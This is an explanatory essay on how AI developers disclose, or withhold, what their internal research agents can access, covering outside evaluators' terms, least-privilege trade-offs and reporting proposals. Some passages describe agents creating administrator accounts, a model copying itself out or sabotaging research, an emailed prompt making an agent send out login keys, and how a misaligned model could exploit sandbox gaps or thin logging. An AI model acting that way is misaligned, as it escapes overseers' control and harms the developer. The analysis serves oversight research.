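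The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Z.ai (the Chinese developer Zhipu) and Meta as respondents to the survey for its summer edition. The first four also took part in 2025, along with xAI, which has since dropped out. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral also didn't respond to the summer survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon weren't among the nine companies in the index.

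| Question | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Answers from other companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When did outside tests happen? | After broad internal deployment | After broad internal deployment | 2025: one before, one partly before. 2026: one before |
| What testing does internal deployment require? | Extra safeguards for models at the "Critical" level | Work under way on evaluations, safeguards and procedures | 2025: one had no formal requirements, one required the same effort as for outside release. 2026: one had formal but less strict requirements |
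| Which safeguards are required? | Referred to the previous answer | Referred to the previous answer | 2025: two chose restricted helpful-only models, one of them with logging. 2026: one chose logging, analysis, live monitoring and misuse measures |

OpenAI's reasoning changed between the two editions. In 2025 it pointed out that it had no models at the Critical level. By 2026 it was concerned about the level below, writing that a model rated "High" for cybersecurity could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage research if it were inclined to and had other abilities, such as working alone for long periods.

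In the same answer, OpenAI described a monitor that reads the full history of every "standard" internal coding agent deployment, including the tools' outputs. The monitor alerts the company to actions that may go against the user's intent or break internal security rules. This description of oversight is fairly specific, but OpenAI did not say there what those agents can open. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the answer predates the July incidents.

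A company could have volunteered details about permissions under "other". One respondent in 2025 used free text to describe a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied by product, type of harm and use. It means very little that companies didn't mention permissions, since the institute hadn't asked about them.

The index's 2026 grades are based on 37 indicators, which include internal monitoring and control but have no separate entry for agents' permissions, so a developer could improve its grade considerably while giving its agents more access. Anthropic got the highest overall grade that year, a C+. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, which would at least give someone a reason to look at permissions early.

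### What METR can see and publish

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for the review, which ran from July 21 to August 11. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and draw on some technical staff's knowledge of the systems. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers had no right to disclose those redactions on their own. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything about its agents' access. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future reviews.

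METR (2026) had better terms when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March. It counted five redactions and checked Anthropic's reason for each. It judged that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also suggested that Anthropic attribute one redaction to operational security as well as public safety. Readers could therefore learn how many passages were redacted and that an outsider had read them, but not what they contained.

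In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it generally tries to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

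Agents' permissions don't fall into any of the three excluded categories, so METR's team should be able to find out which identities Anthropic's agents use and what those identities can access, if it decides to look. It has a reason to look because METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, which would be hard to determine without knowing what the agents can access.

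Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). If one of the categories covers security details, Anthropic could remove a list of the systems its agents can open. METR could then tell readers that the list existed and that they needed it.

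A short verdict would be easier to publish than a list of permissions. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to share evidence and reasoned conclusions because it can't publish everything itself. A month earlier, it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators could verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. METR could, for example, check Anthropic's claim that agents running on Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls. A yes or no would give an attacker little help, and an outsider would have tested the claim.

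Anthropic's other evaluators are less likely to report on permissions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic is paying for that work and already had a business partnership with Accenture. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts model access and free usage from developers.

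### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16) announced agreements with four outside groups. The agreed subjects don't include agents' identities or permissions, but two of the groups could come across them.

| Assessor | Subject | Where permissions might come up | Terms of publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Its review of models' internal use | OpenAI can request redactions, and employees' statements need confirmation |
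| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A planned second assessment, of monitoring, whose scope is not yet agreed | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Unlikely to | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unlikely to | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

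Apollo has the most promising assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims, including one that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One of Apollo's two public reports will cover internal deployment. To judge how serious any attempt was, Apollo would need to know what the model could have reached if it had succeeded.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A list of what OpenAI's agents can access would help an intruder, so the company could plausibly withhold it as a security risk. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

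The rule on employees' statements could matter more. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the agents she runs on a research cluster use her own login. To publish this, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it or find it in code and records within the agreed scope. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

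OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can use OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI's data agent, by contrast, draws on Slack messages to answer employees' questions.

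In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics think the agreements fall well short of that. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). The company replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

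Mowshowitz raises the objection most relevant to permissions, which is that none of the four groups is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, OpenAI wrote in August that it had reduced standing privileges in its research environment. An assessor might happen to see evidence of this, but nobody is assigned to verify it.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for security flaws, since publishing early could help someone exploit them. But the published findings may then describe access that agents had during the assessment but no longer have.

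### Can research agents work with less access?

METR's May finding is about what staff did, and specialists disagree about whether they needed to do it.

The argument for broad access is that an agent needs roughly what a researcher needs to carry a research project from start to finish: code, data, computing power and the results of earlier experiments. Wherever the agent lacks access, a person has to step in, and waiting for that person limits how fast the project can move.

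Long tasks make this worse. Suppose an agent's permissions cover any given step with probability c, independently of the other steps. The chance that it finishes n steps without needing more access is

cⁿ.

If an agent's permissions cover 99% of the steps it needs to take, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without help. Raising coverage to 99.9% increases that chance to about 90%. A company that keeps giving its agents longer tasks will therefore feel pressure to grant the last 1% of access, which may well include the most sensitive systems.

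The formula probably overestimates the problem, because the steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that lacks access to one database may need it twenty times, and a single approval would cover all twenty.

People who favour narrower access point out that companies already restrict what their human engineers can access, even though this can slow releases. Most companies don't give every developer full control of the production servers and the customer database, and they separate writing code from approving it. They could divide agents' work in the same way. One agent might read part of the codebase, test changes in a sandbox and open a pull request, while another with different permissions runs the experiment.

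Agents may even suit tight controls better than people do. An employee who had to request access to specific database rows a thousand times a day would probably quit, but an agent can make each request with little delay. A new agent can also read the documentation and take over a narrow role in minutes. A person or a system still has to judge all those requests, though, and Claude Code's users became less attentive as they handled more of them.

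Part of the disagreement is about which kind of security suits agents. Companies protect themselves from customers mainly with fixed, automatic limits, so that nothing a customer types can open another customer's files. Engineers need much more varied access, so companies rely more on colleagues to approve sensitive actions and investigate odd ones. If research agents need the same access as engineers, fixed limits won't be enough, and there may be far too many agents for people to review. Fixed limits could provide much more of the protection if the work can be split into narrow roles.

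Splitting work among agents has a weakness when the same model fills every role. A fault in one agent is likely to be present in every copy, so removing that agent probably wouldn't solve the problem the way dismissing one careless developer from a team of a hundred could. Copies may also cooperate more readily than people in different jobs would. Narrow roles would then limit them less, since agents that can message one another can combine their access.

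How narrowly developers can limit agents' access depends largely on whether short-lived agents can do most research. An agent that runs for only one job can have permissions for that job alone. If good research turns out to need an agent that remembers months of work across many projects, it will be harder to keep its access narrow, and harder still to remove what it has already read from its memory.

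Anthropic's internal coding agent is some evidence for the narrower approach. It does much of the company's programming without access to production keys and accounts, so that work evidently doesn't require an engineer's full access. Research on training clusters may require broad access, or agents may have it there only because starting one in a terminal where the researcher has already logged in takes no extra work.

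## How much should developers disclose, and what are the reasons for silence?

A developer can argue that its agents pose little risk because they lack the ability, the inclination or the chance to cause serious harm. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) calls these means, motive and opportunity, and recommends that developers give evidence on all three. Developers already publish capability scores and tests of behaviour, which bear on means and motive. Opportunity depends largely on permissions and monitoring, and outsiders need to know the limits on agents' access to test a claim that those limits keep the risk low.

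*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the general case for openness, arguing that if developers publish their safety arguments, other people can see how they justify their decisions.

Readers can also compare a published claim with later incidents. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, and one confirmed case of the model using such a permission would contradict that. In July, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts on a research cluster. If OpenAI had published in May that no research workload could create an account, outsiders would have learned from the incident that a stated control had failed. A lack of known incidents doesn't prove a claim true, however, because an incident that would refute it can go unnoticed for years.

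Disclosure needn't take much work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that use agents for research must already decide what those agents may do. Much of the work of disclosure is therefore writing those decisions down.

### What a list of permissions gives an attacker

An intruder often starts with one ordinary account and has to work out which other accounts give access to something valuable. A public list of agents' permissions would help. If it showed that one team's agents can read stored secret keys, the attacker would know whose inbox to target. Anthropic's security exercise showed that one emailed prompt can be enough to make an agent send out login keys. A company also cannot take the list back after publishing it.

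Delaney and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They would use a confidential annex to give regulators the details of how a company guards against malicious staff, and they note that companies rarely publish penetration tests, for the same reason.

Much of the danger in disclosing permissions comes from detail that the public doesn't need. An attacker wants to know which account opens which server, but someone judging the risk can learn a lot from the classes of system that agents can access. Chan and colleagues rate permission lists as moderately to highly sensitive, depending on the detail. They give two examples of summaries that would be less sensitive: "AI systems cannot autonomously modify production code" and "AI systems can autonomously commit to any repository."

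The example about repositories names no system, but an attacker who read it would know that taking over one coding agent could be enough to change any of the company's code. So a summary's sensitivity also depends on how good the controls are. Publishing tight limits carries little risk, but a company with loose limits has a real security reason to keep quiet, and it is the one the public most needs to know about. That is a good reason to tell a regulator or an evaluator first and fix the problem before publishing, but it doesn't justify telling nobody.

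Disclosure is also harder when agents use employees' credentials. Delaney and colleagues consider reporting on AI misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary than reporting on staff. But an agent that runs on an engineer's login has that engineer's permissions, so a full public account of what the agent can open would reveal some of what the confidential annex is meant to protect. Giving agents service accounts avoids this problem.

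### Text that future models may read

Developers train models on text from the web, so a weakness described in public could end up in the next model's training data. If that model were misaligned, it might already know which routes nobody monitors. An agent that can search the web could also look them up.

Anthropic acted on this concern in August. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company described certain weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. In February and March, a METR researcher had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which the commentary describes as patched.

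Secrecy makes sense for an unpatched vulnerability. The case for it is weaker for ordinary permissions, because an internal agent often has better sources than a public report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 check the August draft for omissions and excessive redaction, and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and the codebase. A model with that much access could learn more about its limits from those sources than from a sentence on a website. Agents can also find out that they lack access to a system by trying to use it.

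Delaney and colleagues want developers to consider misbehaving AI systems as possible readers when deciding what to redact, though they think a model's training data and context are generally easier to control. Anthropic's public report disclosed how little of some internal traffic one monitor samples, so the company evidently doesn't consider every detail of its safeguards too dangerous for a model to read. Knowing this would probably help a misaligned model more than knowing that it can't open the weights.

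### What rivals would learn

Disclosing permissions can reveal how a company does research. If agents can start training runs without asking anyone, a competitor can infer that the company has automated that step, and may do the same. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that details of how a company uses its models could show where in the training pipeline it relies on them. They also worry that if one company visibly moves computing power to internal use, others may feel they have to speed up. Stix and colleagues would give the general public only minimal or high-level information about internal systems, partly to avoid such a race.

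In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic redacted commercially sensitive text if the public benefit didn't justify revealing it. By that test, developers should be able to publish answers to most of the six disclosure questions. A rival learns almost nothing about a developer's research from how long its credentials last, and developers have already published more revealing figures. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), OpenAI has reported on the speed of its experiments, its researchers' use of coding agents for different tasks, and how often people had to step in.

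A company may also stay silent because disclosure would embarrass it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. They suggest outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality would probably make companies more candid, but it would also remove public pressure to improve.

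### Access that changes in an afternoon

Suppose a company published every permission of every agent, and each entry had a 1% chance of changing on any given day, independently of earlier changes. The share of entries that had changed at least once after 90 days would be about

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ = 60%.

Readers would rely on a list that was largely out of date, and the company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer vaguer wording.

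A rule such as "No agent can change its own permissions" can stay true while thousands of individual entries change, and a count of what happened last quarter doesn't go out of date. Anthropic's February risk report had a section on changes to its safeguards since the previous report, which would be a natural place to record a change in such a rule.

Charnock and colleagues would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. Delaney and colleagues would give developers 14 days to provide an update after a change that undermines their safety argument. They recognise that small changes can add up to a much riskier system, but they count the addition of a single new tool as a minor change that can wait for the next quarterly report. That is too slow for changes to permissions. Anthropic's incident-response agent needed only one tool, the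 ability to post in Slack, to get code written.

### The proposal by Charnock and colleagues

Charnock and colleagues at MATS Research in Berkeley propose a specific list of things for developers to report, because California's law and the EU Code leave the content largely open. Their proposal covers any model that developers use for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This scope suits the study of permissions because a model sold to the public can still have sensitive access inside the company.

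Their main table contains 15 example questions in four categories.

| Category | What developers would disclose | What it could reveal about agents' permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and differ from them, benchmark scores, and internal models' share of internal computing | Nothing directly |
| Usage | Kinds of task, how long models run without human steering, and the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Hints, since each task needs some access |
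| Safety mitigations | Safeguards, how the company has stress-tested them, and scores on misalignment tests | Limits on access, if the company counts them as safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, rules for staff, behaviours the company monitors, how it reviews its practices, and which staff have access | Some systems that agents aren't supposed to use |

The public would get a high-level report, redacted where even a summary was too sensitive, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. For example, a company could tell the public that its models generate training data, and tell a regulator which pipelines the models work in and how much autonomy they have. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in each system card, because research that isn't tied to a product release could otherwise go unreported.

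Companies that find 15 questions too many can answer just four of them. These cover which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training pipeline human experts review. A company could mention permissions in its answer about safeguards, but none of the four questions is about permissions.

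Charnock and colleagues never ask whose identity an agent acts under. On access, they ask roughly how many employees can use the internal models and how senior those employees are. Their question about prohibited uses comes closest to covering agents' permissions, and its examples include unsupervised access to customer data and access to computing clusters. But a company could forbid an engineer's agent to read customer data while running it under a login that can read all of it. The company could answer all 15 questions in full without revealing what that login can read or how long the agent's credentials last.

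The gap is understandable in a list that covers topics from benchmarks to incident reporting, and Charnock and colleagues say the list isn't exhaustive. Adding another governance question, about whose identity internal agents act under and which permissions they have, would close much of the gap.

They also concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the company's systems. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because others can use the written record against them. This argument is stronger for false statements than for omissions, which leave nothing in the record to contradict.

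### Earlier proposals

Some earlier proposals came closer to covering permissions. In 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended internal usage policies that define who may use a company's most advanced systems and for what. Companies would share these policies with the staff concerned and, in some cases, with government agencies. A footnote adds that the policies could also cover what an AI system itself may access, which would fit with treating the system as a "principal" that has its own identity and access control. Stix and colleagues also list expiring authorisation tokens among the technical controls companies could install, but do not propose publishing information about them.

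In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney argued that the industry's security was probably too weak to withstand sophisticated attackers such as nation-states. Charnock and colleagues credit them with proposing outside oversight and regular reports on internal models.

The most direct precedent is the "AI permission list" that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 as one of 14 measures of automated AI research. A company would list actions such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data, and record how much human approval an AI system needs by default for each, along with notable exceptions. Chan and colleagues warn that the list may not match practice, because staff might grant exceptions easily or approve requests without really checking them. They recommend that companies keep such lists, but the lists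 are not among the four measures they consider promising for confidential reporting to governments.

Delaney and colleagues ask whether models can run commands or change code, and if so "at what privilege level and with what scope restrictions." They also ask whether models can widen their own access, and how much AI-written code goes into production without human review. They want companies to explain why they leave out any category of evidence, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

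Together, these proposals touch on identity, the breadth of access, closed systems and who can widen access. They contain much less about credential lifetimes and whether agents can be distinguished from people in logs.

### An illustrative disclosure

The eight lines below illustrate how a developer could answer all six disclosure questions without naming a system. The company and every figure are invented.

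| Subject | What the company would publish for one quarter |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Agents took 55% of their actions under service accounts, 30% under delegated identities and 15% under employees' logins. |
| Breadth | Delegated identities have only some of the employee's permissions and no others. Some service accounts can open systems that the person asking can't. |
| Closed systems | No service account or delegated identity can read model weights, change a training run, use production keys or edit agents' logs. |
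| Sandbox | Some employees' logins can do these things, and only a sandbox stops agents on those logins from doing them. |
| Lifetime | Delegated credentials last up to 1 hour, employees' logins up to 12 and service-account credentials up to 24. |
| Approval | The system's owner and a security manager must both approve wider access. No agent can approve or make the change. |
| Exceptions | The company granted 12 temporary exceptions to the rule on closed systems, the longest for nine days. |
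| Logs | The systems that agents used recorded the agent's identity for 85% of actions. For the rest, only the agent's session record tells it from the employee. |

An attacker would gain little from most of this. The line on closed systems mainly shows which accounts aren't worth stealing. A thief could learn from the lifetimes how quickly to act, but many tokens contain their own expiry time. The approval line identifies two roles that someone could impersonate, though most large companies have similar ones. The sandbox line is much more useful, because it reveals that breaking one sandbox on the right employee's machine could lead to the weights.

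A misaligned model could learn from the same line which boundary to attack. It could also learn from the line on logs that it leaves less of a trace when it uses an employee's login, and from the exceptions that the company sometimes opens closed systems. An agent inside the company could probably discover these last two facts without the disclosure.

Rivals might infer from the identity line that agents do most of their work outside employees' own logins, but they wouldn't learn what the work is or how much there is. Clinton's figures for AI-written code at Anthropic are at least as revealing.

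The lines on identity, exceptions and logs report counts from a finished quarter, so they can't go out of date. The other lines state rules, and the company would have to publish a correction if it changed a rule before the next report.

The sandbox line would therefore still be too sensitive to publish, as would any detail about which systems the 12 exceptions opened. It is less clear whether the line on logs is too sensitive. The company could give the sandbox line to a regulator or an embedded evaluator, and tell the public that it had withheld one line for security reasons. But without that line, a hurried reader would think the weights were closed to every agent, so the company would have to state in the public version that the rule on closed systems covers only the identities behind 85% of actions.

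Readers would also need some idea of which figures should cause concern. If the share of actions under employees' logins rose from 15% to 40%, readers would see the change, but the disclosure would not oblige the company to respond. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish about automated research have the same weakness. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, neither company has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.
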